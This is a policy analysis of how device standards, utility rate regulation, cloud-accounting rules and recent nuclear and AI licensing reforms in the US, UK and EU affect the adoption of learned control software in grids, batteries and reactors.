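| IEEE 1547 and UL 1741 (US device standards) | How a single unit responds to abnormal voltage and frequency | Instructions to many units at once |
| NERC standards for inverter-based resources | Whether larger plants stay connected and record faults | Homes and small businesses |
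| EU cybersecurity laws | The security of products and of important operators | Whether a legitimate instruction is safe for the grid |
| EU funding limits of 2026 | Who makes the inverters in EU-funded projects | Other new projects and inverters already in use |

IEEE 1547 sets out how small generators and batteries must behave when they connect to a local grid, and UL 1741 is the test that a laboratory applies to the product. The tests are thorough. In one round, NLR, a US national energy laboratory, put inverters through 56 voltage tests and 56 frequency tests, each at 20% and at full power. But the laboratory tests a device on a bench, with the settings it has that day.

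For larger plants, the US energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC in October 2023 to write standards for inverter-based resources (Henry, *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901*). Three were in place by July 2025. They require plants to record disturbances, stay connected through them and investigate unexpected losses of output. FERC (2025) allows exemptions from the requirement to stay connected for older plants whose hardware can't comply, and has asked NERC to report on how the exemptions affect reliability.

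The standards apply only to plants of at least 20 MVA (roughly 20 MW) that connect at 60 kilovolts or more (Steptoe, *NERC proposes which reliability standards will initially be applicable to non-BES IBRs*). The pool of home batteries is 50 times that size, but each battery is far too small to be covered. According to FERC (2026), NERC has since proposed a definition of small distributed resources and new requirements for modelling data. These would give planners better information about the resources but would not regulate who controls them.

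Europe's rules are mostly about security. The NIS2 directive regulates operators of essential services, but rooftop systems are usually operated by homeowners. DNV found that installers, aggregators and manufacturers with remote access don't face the usual requirements for critical infrastructure, though it considers the largest aggregators already well regulated. The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly every digital product, but most of its requirements apply only from December 2027, and an inverter bought before then could still be running in 2040.

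In April 2026 the European Commission stopped EU money from paying for inverters from suppliers it considers high-risk, including every Chinese maker. Projects already under way could qualify for a transition period if their backers submitted them before 1 November, according to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that the limits affect 21 GW of demand between 2027 and 2030 (Energy Global, *Wood Mackenzie*), which is around 6% of what Europe would buy in those years at the 2025 rate of about 90 GW a year. The limits don't apply to member states' own purchases, and Chinese inverters already in use can stay, as DW reports. Lithuania has gone further, restricting remote control of inverters since May 2025 and extending the rules to existing installations a year later. In October 2026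 a group advising the Commission recommended limits in every part of the solar market, including plug-in systems, according to *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026).

None of these rules requires the optimiser in the cloud to be certified. The pool's total power can swing by 2,000 MW in a few seconds even if every battery has passed its laboratory test and every instruction is genuine and within the battery's limits. Process plants have a similar gap, but a plant's owner must keep a hazard study up to date, while no one has to write one for a pool of home batteries.

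Grid operators test aggregators that want to sell them reserves, checking whether the pool of devices delivers what was promised at the promised speed. These tests are useful evidence, but the aggregator knows it is being tested, and the results don't cover what the software does on other days or after its next update.

### How good the safeguards are

An inverter can't deliver more than its rated power whatever the cloud sends, and it disconnects if the voltage goes too far out of range. These limits protect the device and the people near it well, but they did not protect the Iberian grid, where much of the damage came from devices disconnecting to protect themselves. In many cases the limits are set in software, which a manufacturer can rewrite remotely, as one did in Hawaii. They would be a more independent safeguard if changing them required someone at the site or approval from the grid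 operator. DNV recommends keeping remote control of large groups of devices, including by software update, within the EU or countries with comparable security. Ali and colleagues list certifying local fallbacks and safely updating learned models among the unsolved problems of cloud control.

Some limits would cost little. A device standard could have each battery start a new instruction after a random delay or change its output gradually. If the pool spread its 2,000 MW swing over ten minutes, other power stations would have to adjust by about 3 MW a second, which is much easier than matching a sudden swing. IEEE 1547 already applies this idea to small units reconnecting after an outage. The drawback is that the pool would respond more slowly, and fast response is part of what aggregators sell.

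Diversity is a second defence. SolarPower Europe argues that millions of small systems are a harder target than a few large power stations. This is true for physical attacks and equipment failures, but less true for software, because Huawei and Sungrow together supplied about 48% of the inverters shipped to Europe up to 2023. Chinese makers as a group supplied over 80% in 2025. They are separate companies with separate software, so a programming mistake at one wouldn't spread to the others, but this doesn't address the concern that one state could influence all of them. The IEA estimates that buying inverters from other countries adds just under 2% to the cost of a large project and 3 to 4% to a typical home system, though about 20% where the home uses microinverters.

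Devices from many makers still behave alike when they all follow one rule, such as Germany's 50.2 hertz rule or Spain's fixed proportion rule. Rival optimisers could also act alike without a shared rule, because they respond to the same prices. If five aggregators each forecast a price jump at 18:00, all five will discharge their batteries at 18:00. The Iberian panel found that changes in plants' schedules, which follow the market, had caused fast swings in output before any software was learning from prices.

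Aggregators also have good reason to avoid errors that show up as missed deliveries, because they earn payments for delivering power, pay penalties when they don't, and need households to stay signed up. They have much less reason to worry about a pool that delivers exactly what it sold but disturbs the voltage in doing so, because the cost of a blackout falls on everyone connected to the grid. Investigators took 11 months to explain the Iberian blackout, and missing fault records left some of the disconnections unexplained. An aggregator whose software contributed to such an event might never learn of it or have to pay for it.

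## How utilities earn money, and what that does to the pace of automation

Aggregators make money by moving power at the right moment. Most of the utilities whose wires carry that power make money by owning equipment, and this affects which software they buy. Investor-owned companies serve about three quarters of American electricity and gas customers, and a state commission decides what each company may charge. Brockbank, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Accounting*, give the formula that commissions use:

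revenue = rate base × rate of return + operating expenses

The rate base is the capital investment on which the company may earn a return, such as lines, substations and the computers it owns. Salaries, maintenance and service contracts are operating expenses, which customers repay without a markup. Every few years the company files a rate case, in which the commission looks at a year's costs and sets prices that should cover them (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025, *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*). The commission also sets a percentage return for shareholders, who typically fund about half the rate base while lenders fund the rest.

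The commission permits this return but doesn't guarantee it. The New Orleans electricity company reported in its *E-NO annual FRP filing* (2026) that it earned 7.55% on shareholders' money, below the allowed 8.85 to 9.85%, and asked for $17 million more in revenue.

### What a control system earns

Suppose a utility buys a control system for $10 million, writes it off in equal parts over 15 years and funds half of it with shareholders' money at a 9.5% return. In the first year shareholders earn

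$10 million × ½ × 9.5% = $475,000

The system's book value falls by a fifteenth of the purchase price each year, and the profit falls with it. Over 15 years the profit adds up to eight times the first year's, or $3.8 million. If lenders charge 5% on the borrowed half, customers pay $15.8 million in total, ignoring tax. A cloud subscription that did the same job for $900,000 a year would cost customers $13.5 million over the same period and earn shareholders nothing.

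The $3.8 million overstates the utility's incentive to own the system, because shareholders could have invested their money elsewhere. If similar investments pay 7.5%, their gain from owning the system is the extra two percentage points, or about $800,000 over its life.

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this gap distorts what a company buys. Suppose capital costs the company r and the regulator caps its return at a higher rate, s. The company then makes the most profit by choosing equipment as if capital cost only

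r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how tightly the cap restricts profit. With r at 7.5%, s at 9.5% and λ at one half, the company behaves as if capital cost 5.5%. It buys more equipment, and less labour and fewer services, than the cheapest way of serving its customers requires. The model assumes that the cap applies all the time. In practice prices stay fixed between rate cases, and a company that cuts its expenses in the meantime keeps the savings, which weakens the bias.

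For decades economists found little solid evidence of the effect. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis used four decades of American rate cases to estimate that commissions had allowed shareholders returns one to five percentage points above the cost of equity. Each extra point was associated with 3 to 4% more capital. In a later version of the paper, they put the increase at 2 to 4%, which for the New Orleans company would be $24 million to $48 million of extra equipment. This is a correlation within each utility over time, so other changes may explain part of it. They also found that customers lose far more from the high return itself than from the unneeded equipment.

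The bias is therefore modest, and it doesn't always slow automation. It favours replacing old relays and controllers, which may bring learned software into substations sooner. But it discourages utilities from renting software, and even more from using software that makes construction unnecessary. If an optimiser found enough extra capacity in existing lines to avoid building a $50 million substation, shareholders would forgo about $2.4 million of profit in the first year alone.

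### Subscriptions that earn a return

In a survey of 152 American utilities cited by Brockbank and colleagues, 58% had chosen software on their own computers over a cloud service because the cloud service earned them no return. According to Utility Dive, the national association of state utility commissioners, NARUC, passed a resolution in 2016 encouraging commissions to allow a return on cloud services.

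New York had already ruled in 2016 that a utility may pay for several years of a service in advance and put the unused part of the payment in its rate base, according to Coley Girouard of the business group Advanced Energy Economy. If the utility in the example bought its subscription in five prepaid three-year contracts, shareholders would earn about $1.3 million over 15 years, a third of what they would earn on the purchased system. Girouard points out that shorter contracts earn less, and that a service much cheaper than the equipment it replaces still reduces profits.

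After nearly three years of discussion, Illinois commissioners voted three to two against letting utilities treat 80% of cloud costs as capital, partly because lawmakers worried about customers' bills, according to Utility Dive. Another objection, in a presentation published by NARUC, is that utilities already earn a return on cloud fees through working capital, the money that covers bills until customers pay. That is correct, but the return is tiny, roughly $5,000 a year if customers' payments arrive 45 days after the utility pays for its $900,000 subscription.

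Accounting rules have changed in the same direction as New York's policy. In 2018 the body that sets American accounting standards let companies record the cost of setting up a cloud service as an asset, and FERC did the same for utilities in December 2019. Brockbank and colleagues compared 41 utilities that seemed to have approval to earn a return on cloud costs with 15 that hadn't asked. The first group's recorded cloud spending rose from about $3 million in 2017 to almost $82 million in 2022. Some of the increase may be existing spending recorded differently, since the researchers counted only costs recorded as assets, and a utility without approval would have recorded the same costs as expenses.

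They also found that outages shortened by 46 to 55 minutes more in the first group than in the second, though they became no less frequent. That is a surprisingly large benefit from an average of under $2 million per utility, and with only 15 companies for comparison, something else probably contributed.

Letting utilities earn a return on cloud subscriptions should speed up the automation of forecasting and planning more than that of closed-loop control, because security rules usually keep cloud software out of control networks. A utility could already add a learned controller that runs on its own server to the rate base, like any other purchased software.

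### Britain's rule on total spending

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, went further by setting one allowance for both running costs and investment. The Australian Energy Market Commission's *Total expenditure frameworks* (2017) explains that Ofgem was responding to growing evidence that companies preferred capital spending. Ofgem wanted companies to be "indifferent" between capital spending and running costs, according to the magazine Utility Week.

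Under this system, a fixed share of the company's spending goes into its asset base and earns a return, and customers repay the rest at once. ARERA, the Italian regulator, calls these "slow money" and "fast money" in its *Methodology review*. Suppose Ofgem allows £10 million for a job, the company does it for £6 million with rented software, and the fixed share is 70%. Then £4.2 million earns a return even though the company bought no equipment. The company also keeps part of the £4 million it saved. Oxera, an economic consultancy, puts this part at 50% for gas distribution in *RIIO-3 Final Determinations*, or £2 million in this example.

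Oxera's *Ofgem's RIIO-ED3 SSMD* (2026) describes Ofgem's rules for local electricity networks from 2028 to 2033, which set separate allowances for building and for flexibility, meaning payments to customers who shift their demand. Companies will have to consider flexibility before they build, but will mostly lose the chance to profit from choosing it. Ofgem was concerned that a company could deliver less than it had promised and present the difference as efficiency. A company that uses a learned optimiser to avoid building a substation could face the same suspicion.

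### Who pays when it goes wrong

A commission lets a utility charge customers for an investment only if the spending was prudent. If new software caused a blackout, the commission could decide that managers should have tested it better and make shareholders pay for the damage. Commissions do reject costs after companies have spent the money. In December 2025, in a case that didn't involve a software failure, Illinois cut $25.4 million, about 9%, from Commonwealth Edison's $268.5 million request, according to the Illinois Commerce Commission's *ICC issues decision on ComEd rate reconciliation* (2025).

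A utility's shareholders stop gaining from new software at the next rate case, but they bear its risk for as long as it runs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a learned system cuts maintenance costs by $2 million a year and runs for 15 years, and that the next rate case comes after three. Shareholders keep $6 million, and customers get the savings from then on. If a blackout that the commission blamed on the system would cost shareholders $200 million, they lose money on average when the chance of such a blackout is more than about one in 500 a year. If the customers' savings counted too, the total gain would be $30 million and the break-even chance one in 100 a year. Shareholders therefore have reason to refuse some software that would be worthwhile overall. But a large blackout can cost the public far more than any sum a commission charges to shareholders, so their caution may still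 be about right.

For fuel, the company may gain nothing at all, because many commissions adjust prices automatically when fuel costs change.

A company can defend itself better if it can show why its software acted as it did. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

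The prudence standard could eventually speed up automation instead of slowing it. If most utilities used a tool that spots failing equipment, a commission might ask why the one company without it had not prevented a transformer fire.

### Pressure to move faster

Data centres put the strongest pressure on utilities to automate. In February 2026, large new customers requesting about 11.9 GW were waiting for a grid connection in New York, with more than 8.3 GW of that added in 2025, according to Best Law Firms' *NYPSC Institutes Proceeding on Large-Load Interconnection Reform*. Developers abandon many of the projects in such queues. But utilities can't build lines as quickly as data centres want to connect, so software that finds spare capacity lets them connect paying customers earlier. The utility can still build the line later and earn its return, so this use of AI suits shareholders as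 well as customers.

Demand growth also makes regulators more careful about spending. E&E News' *Illinois moves to blunt rate hikes tied to data centers* describes an investigation into how to protect other customers from rising bills. Colorado's utility regulator (Colorado PUC, 2025) listed the effect of utilities' financial incentives on capital spending as a matter for future consideration.

Retirement adds to the pressure, since companies could use software to record what departing staff know about the older equipment.

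Government funding makes it cheaper for utilities to try AI. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). Tools for connection studies and operator support leave decisions to people, but tools that manage grid operations could come to include closed-loop control. Federal grants after 2009 greatly increased the number of grid sensors but brought few of them into automatic control, which is a reason to doubt that the new funding will lead to closed-loop control.

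### What utilities use AI for now

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations, and their policies for it, within 60 days. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls this an audit, but the commission is starting from the utilities' own accounts. The commission defines AI to include systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The lists will be most useful if they show which systems act without a person's approval.

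*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions the use of AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it also uses AI for mapping and to find equipment problems early. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that Duke Energy and PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, use AI to speed up parts of the process of connecting new power to the grid.

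| Use | Examples | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Demand, weather and outages | Planners and control room staff |
| Inspection and maintenance | Con Edison's inspections, the New York Power Authority's drone images of vegetation | Repair and tree-cutting crews |
| Planning studies | Spare capacity at National Grid, connections at PJM and Duke | Engineers |
| Customer service | Con Edison | Staff or software, with no effect on grid equipment |
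| Demand response and aggregation | Groups of devices in homes and businesses | Often software, with no approval of each instruction |

Only the last row regularly includes closed-loop control, and most of the equipment there belongs to customers. Trade reporting supplies only examples, so it can't show what share of all AI use each row represents. It may also miss learned models inside products that a utility bought as ordinary control software. Still, none of the New York examples, as their users describe them, involves AI operating grid equipment on its own. Suppliers to power stations also stress conventional control. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), a Siemens Energy manager says that AI in power stations depends on control systems that operators trust.

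### Owners who keep their savings

A publicly owned water utility has no shareholders and earns no return on its pumps, so it has no profit motive to prefer equipment to services. If a learned optimiser cut its $2 million annual electricity bill by 10%, the town would have $200,000 a year for pipe repairs or lower bills. But the utility's managers, like those of a chemical plant, would gain little personally from approving the optimiser. Government loans for waterworks also generally cover construction but not running costs, which recreates some of the bias towards equipment.

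Independent generators, which own power stations and sell into the market, have much more to gain. Suppose a 500-megawatt gas plant runs at 60% of capacity over the year and its fuel costs $25 per megawatt-hour. Software that cut fuel use by 1% would save about $660,000 a year, and the owner would keep the savings as long as rivals didn't catch up and push prices down. The owner would also pay for mistakes. If the plant earns $15 per megawatt-hour above the cost of fuel, losing a day at full output would cost $180,000, and four such days a year would cancel the savings.

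| Owner | Profit from owning equipment | Who keeps the savings | Who pays if the software fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| US investor-owned utility | Yes | The company until the next rate case, then customers | Customers, or shareholders if the commission finds imprudence |
| British network company | Yes, on a fixed share of all spending | Company and customers share them | Company and customers share the extra cost |
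| Public water utility | No | The town | The town |
| Independent generator | Only what the market pays | The owner, until competition lowers prices | The owner for lost output, everyone on the grid for a blackout |

Judging by financial incentives alone, independent generators should be the first of these owners to put learned software in closed-loop control. Google and the Japanese chemical plant described earlier fit that expectation, since both kept what they saved on energy. But a generator, like an aggregator, has little reason to worry about how its software affects the rest of the grid.

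## Political drives since 2024 to speed safety licensing

Governments want new power stations and data centres sooner than companies and regulators have been delivering them. Since 2024 the United States and Britain have set out to speed up nuclear licensing, and the European Union has postponed its rules on high-risk AI. Most of these measures concern sites, paperwork and deadlines. The few that change who must approve the software that runs or shuts down a plant matter most for machine learning.

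### New deadlines for American reactors

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, cut the fees that the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors and set a target of 25 months for deciding on some new reactors at existing nuclear sites. It also required the NRC to work out how to staff and oversee microreactors, which are small enough to build in a factory. The Act did not change the technical requirements for protection systems.

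President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to keep existing reactors running within a year. It also required the agency to rewrite its regulations. Proposed rules were due by February 2026 and final ones by November, according to Glitchwire's *NRC Proposes Part 57*.

An 18-month review is fast by past standards. The NRC took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's construction permit in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the planned 27. However, a construction permit needs only a preliminary design, so much of the detailed work on a reactor's control system comes later, with the operating licence.

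The NRC expected to miss the November deadline for most of the rewrite. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 28 rules under the order, and as of 1 September, the agency expected to finish 15 of them in 2027. The table shows the measures most relevant to control systems, along with some that came from other laws or earlier plans.

| NRC measure | Stage | Effect on control and protection software |
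|---|---|---|
| Part 53, a licensing route for new types of reactor | In force since April 2026 | Changes who may operate a reactor |
| Faster hearings | Final rules in April and October 2026 | None |
| Use of test results from other departments | Final rule in October 2026 | Earlier approval of a design, including its controls, can count as evidence |
| Newer standard for safety-system electronics | Proposed December 2025, final rule planned for October 2026 | Replaces the 1991 edition with the 2018 one |
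| Part 57, for microreactors | Proposed May 2026, final rule planned for January 2027 | Allows remote and autonomous operation |
| Main reactor licensing rule | Proposed July 2026, final rule planned for February 2027 | Lets owners make more changes without prior approval |
| Guidance on digital upgrades | Draft of November 2026 | Opens the same route to protection systems |

The update to the electronics standard would have happened without the order. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) explains that the work had already begun. The update would require designers to address common-cause failure, in line with the policy the commissioners approved in 2023.

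### Replacing a protection system without asking first

NRC regulation 50.59 lets an owner change a plant without prior approval if the change adds no more than minimal risk. Owners have used it for many digital upgrades, but guidance from 2002 seemed to exclude the reactor protection system and the system that starts emergency cooling. In November 2026 the NRC proposed deleting that language, which it said "gave a mistaken impression", according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). Comments were due 30 days after the proposal was published on 20 November.

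Of the American measures, this one affects protection software most directly. It could spare some owners the kind of review that took two years at Oconee and more than three at Limerick, although the largest upgrades may still need a licence change. Owners would still have to consider whether one software fault could disable every channel. A supplement to the guidance (NRC, 2018) explains how to address this question in a written qualitative assessment, which relies on engineering judgement about matters such as the design and its operating record.

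A learned protection function would do badly in an honest assessment of this kind because it would have little operating record and engineers couldn't inspect its logic. But the owner's engineers would make that assessment, and NRC inspectors might not see it until the system was running.

The main reactor licensing rule would let owners support such judgements with risk calculations. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of independent experts, gives the limits in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Any increase that a change causes in the yearly chance of core damage would have to be less than 5 in 10 million, and the plant's total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000.

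In the invented reactor from the earlier section on nuclear plants, shared software that failed once in 1,000 demands added a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of core damage. That is 20 times this limit, leaving aside the risk from the old system. The backup cut the chance to 1 in 10 million, so the change would pass. But it would also pass without a backup if the owner assumed that the software fails only once in 100,000 demands. Engineers would need about 460,000 test demands without a failure to support that assumption at 99% confidence.

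The rule would also require the owner to keep adequate safety margins and layers of defence, which ought to stop an owner from removing the backup based on a guess. But the committee pointed out that the draft guidance gives owners little help in deciding whether they have met these requirements. NRC staff currently check such judgements when they review a licence change. The committee recommended that staff focus early inspections on the changes that owners approve themselves.

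Small changes can also add up. A plant that starts with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of core damage could make about 180 changes, each just under the limit for a single change, before it reached the ceiling on total risk. The drift towards the edge of safety that Rasmussen described would then happen within the rules, though the owner would have to keep count of the changes.

The committee also found a gap in the proposed quality requirements for software. A new, optional set of quality rules for repeat copies of a reactor would require digital controls to work in the accidents the plant is designed for. The committee noted that this requirement wouldn't cover equipment with other purposes, such as providing an extra layer of defence. It could therefore miss some backups for protection systems, which don't have to be safety-grade.

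The proposed rule would also let an owner change some of the computer models used in safety analysis without NRC approval, if the agency has already approved the owner's programme for checking models. This resembles the change plans for medical devices. The committee wanted the guidance to define modelling broadly enough to include digital twins, which are running simulations of a plant. Learned models could therefore be used in safety analysis before any are used to move control rods.

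### Reactors without an operator on site

Part 57 goes further towards closed-loop control. The NRC says applicants may include design features for off-site or autonomous operation, and POWER reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. An operator responsible for ten reactors can't approve every adjustment, so these plants would skip the advisory mode in which older plants would probably try out machine learning.

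Autonomous operation doesn't require machine learning. Conventional logic can hold a small reactor at its set power, and in many designs the chain reaction slows by itself as the fuel heats up. The proposed rule covers only reactors that meet strict entry criteria, meant to ensure that even a severe accident would do limited harm. Such a reactor is more like the pressure vessel with its relief valve than like an aircraft, so it is a plausible first place for a learned controller in nuclear power. But in a fleet, identical reactors running identical software could all malfunction on the same day, with one person watching them.

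The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* supports lighter licensing for low-risk reactors, but says that whether the rule works will depend partly on the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation. Part 53, already in force, makes a smaller change. According to slides from the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), it allows "generally licensed" operators, who don't each need an individual licence from the NRC.

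### Pilot reactors

On the same day as the NRC order, Trump signed another that set up a pilot programme at the Department of Energy, which lets companies build and run test reactors with the department's authorisation instead of an NRC licence. The department chose 11 projects in August 2025. According to Nuclear News' *NEPA review changes coming under NRC proposed rule*, the goal was for three reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026.

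The programme could affect control systems well beyond the test reactors. In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets a company applying for a commercial licence rely on an earlier authorisation by the Energy or War Department. Under the president's order, the NRC should review only the risks that commercial use adds. In July 2025, E&E News reported that an official from the administration's cost-cutting team had told the NRC to expect to "rubber stamp" designs the departments had tested.

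According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements under the final rule and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. How closely NRC staff examine a control system that another department has already accepted will depend on how they apply the rule. The test results will provide little evidence about rare failures. If three reactors each ran for a year without a dangerous control failure, that would show with 99% confidence only that such failures happen less than about 1.5 times a year at each reactor.

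### Data centres and large connections

A July 2025 executive order sped up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power. It covers environmental reviews and federal land, not control software. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to take over the rules for connecting customers larger than 20 MW to the transmission grid. He proposed faster connection studies for customers that agree to use less power when the grid is short of it.

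That offer affects control because a person or a program has to decide when to cut the power and by how much. A data centre company with good forecasting software could do this well, and would probably automate it. Texas dealt with the same problem in 2025 by requiring new customers of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them in an emergency. This equipment is a conventional protection layer that works regardless of what software the customer runs.

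### Whether the slow reviews made reactors safer

Supporters of the American changes say that much of the review effort had little to do with safety. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* cites the NRC's view that some of the design changes it reviewed during Vogtle's construction "may not have been important to safety". NRC officials estimate that the main rule could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC estimates that the microreactor rule could save $3.76 billion to $11.84 billion, mostly through fewer exemption requests and shorter reviews. These forecasts come from an agency under orders to make savings, and they depend on how many reactors companies build.

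There is little evidence that the long American wait for digital protection systems made reactors safer, which gives some support to the case for faster licensing.

Critics mostly object to how the government is speeding up the reviews. Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. Hanson, a former chair, said the dismissal was without cause and broke with the law and precedent that protect independent agencies. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, has argued that a nuclear regulator without independence from politics and industry raises the risk of an accident. A separate order from February 2025 requires independent agencies to submit important rules for White House review.

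The NRC has also lost staff. ProPublica reported in 2026 that more than 400 people had left since Trump took office, from an agency with about 2,900 budgeted positions. Few people anywhere can assess a digital protection system, and fewer could assess one that uses machine learning. If the agency loses these specialists while its workload grows, the remaining staff may meet the deadlines by checking less, or they may refuse anything unfamiliar, which would slow the adoption of machine learning.

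Outside experts are also getting a smaller role. A rule announced in November 2026 limits the advisory committee to safety-significant issues, such as truly novel designs, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. It could work well if the committee spends the time it saves on the hardest cases, and a learned controller would surely count as novel. But in July the committee found a gap in the software requirements that was a detail in a 553-page proposal about many other things, and with a narrower scope it could more easily miss similar gaps.

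Accident records won't soon show whether faster licensing has made reactors less safe. If each of the 94 American reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, there would be one such accident about every 106 years on average. If weaker reviews doubled the risk, the average would be one every 53 years, and decades could pass without an accident in either case. Shutdown rates and faults found by inspectors would show a change sooner, provided that there are still enough inspectors to find the faults.

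### Britain's nuclear taskforce

The British government set up a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in 2025 under the economist John Fingleton, a former head of the competition regulator. Its final report that November made 47 recommendations, including a single commission to lead where several regulators overlap and a clearer test for when a further safety measure costs too much for the risk it removes. The government accepted the recommendations in principle within days and promised to carry them out within two years, subject to Parliament's timetable.

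Most of the proposals concern planning, wildlife rules and duplicated reviews, but the cost test is the one that could affect control systems. Hinkley Point C, under construction in Somerset, will have a backup protection system that doesn't depend on software, as British regulators wanted. A regulator with a stricter cost test might ask whether the next plant needs one. The regulator could well decide that it does, because the backup covers a failure whose probability nobody can measure. But a developer could now ask the regulator to explain its reasoning in terms of cost, and a weak backup would make any future learned controller much harder to justify.

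### Europe's high-risk class and its delay

The EU's AI Act has a critical infrastructure class for AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers of these systems must manage risks, check training data, keep records, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Of the measures in this section, the Act applies most clearly to machine learning in infrastructure.

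The high-risk class may leave out some models that control critical infrastructure. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A recital, which guides how courts read the law, adds that in critical infrastructure these are systems that protect the equipment or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to work. It gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. A learned alarm at the town waterworks described earlier would therefore be high-risk. The learned model that chooses the pressure at the pumps could fall outside the class because its purpose is to help run the network, although its mistakes could do more damage than the alarm's. A regulator could reasonably argue from the main definition that this model is high-risk too.

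The Act also lets makers of systems in this class check their own compliance without an outside assessor. IEC 61511, by contrast, calls for an independent review of a plant's shutdown system. Chemical plants aren't on the list, though other parts of the Act may cover AI in the machinery they buy.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, moved the date for this class to December 2027, largely because the technical standards that makers need weren't ready. The delay can have effects that last much longer than 16 months, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A utility that installs a learned pressure alarm in 2027 might run it for ten years without the Act's high-risk rules applying. Companies with a product nearly ready therefore have a reason to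 sell it before the deadline.

### Moves in the other direction

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for stricter rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

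All three bills target the companies that develop such models, and a small network trained on one refinery's records would probably be too weak to qualify. The bills could still affect a plant indirectly. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. If a water utility let a frontier model run its pumps and the model flooded a street, the developer might have to pay. Developers might therefore forbid such uses in their contracts, which would slow machine learning in control more than any of the bills' provisions on infrastructure.

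Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mostly restricts the state's power to regulate computing, but it also requires a risk management policy where an AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The company running the system writes its own policy and may do so after the system is in use.
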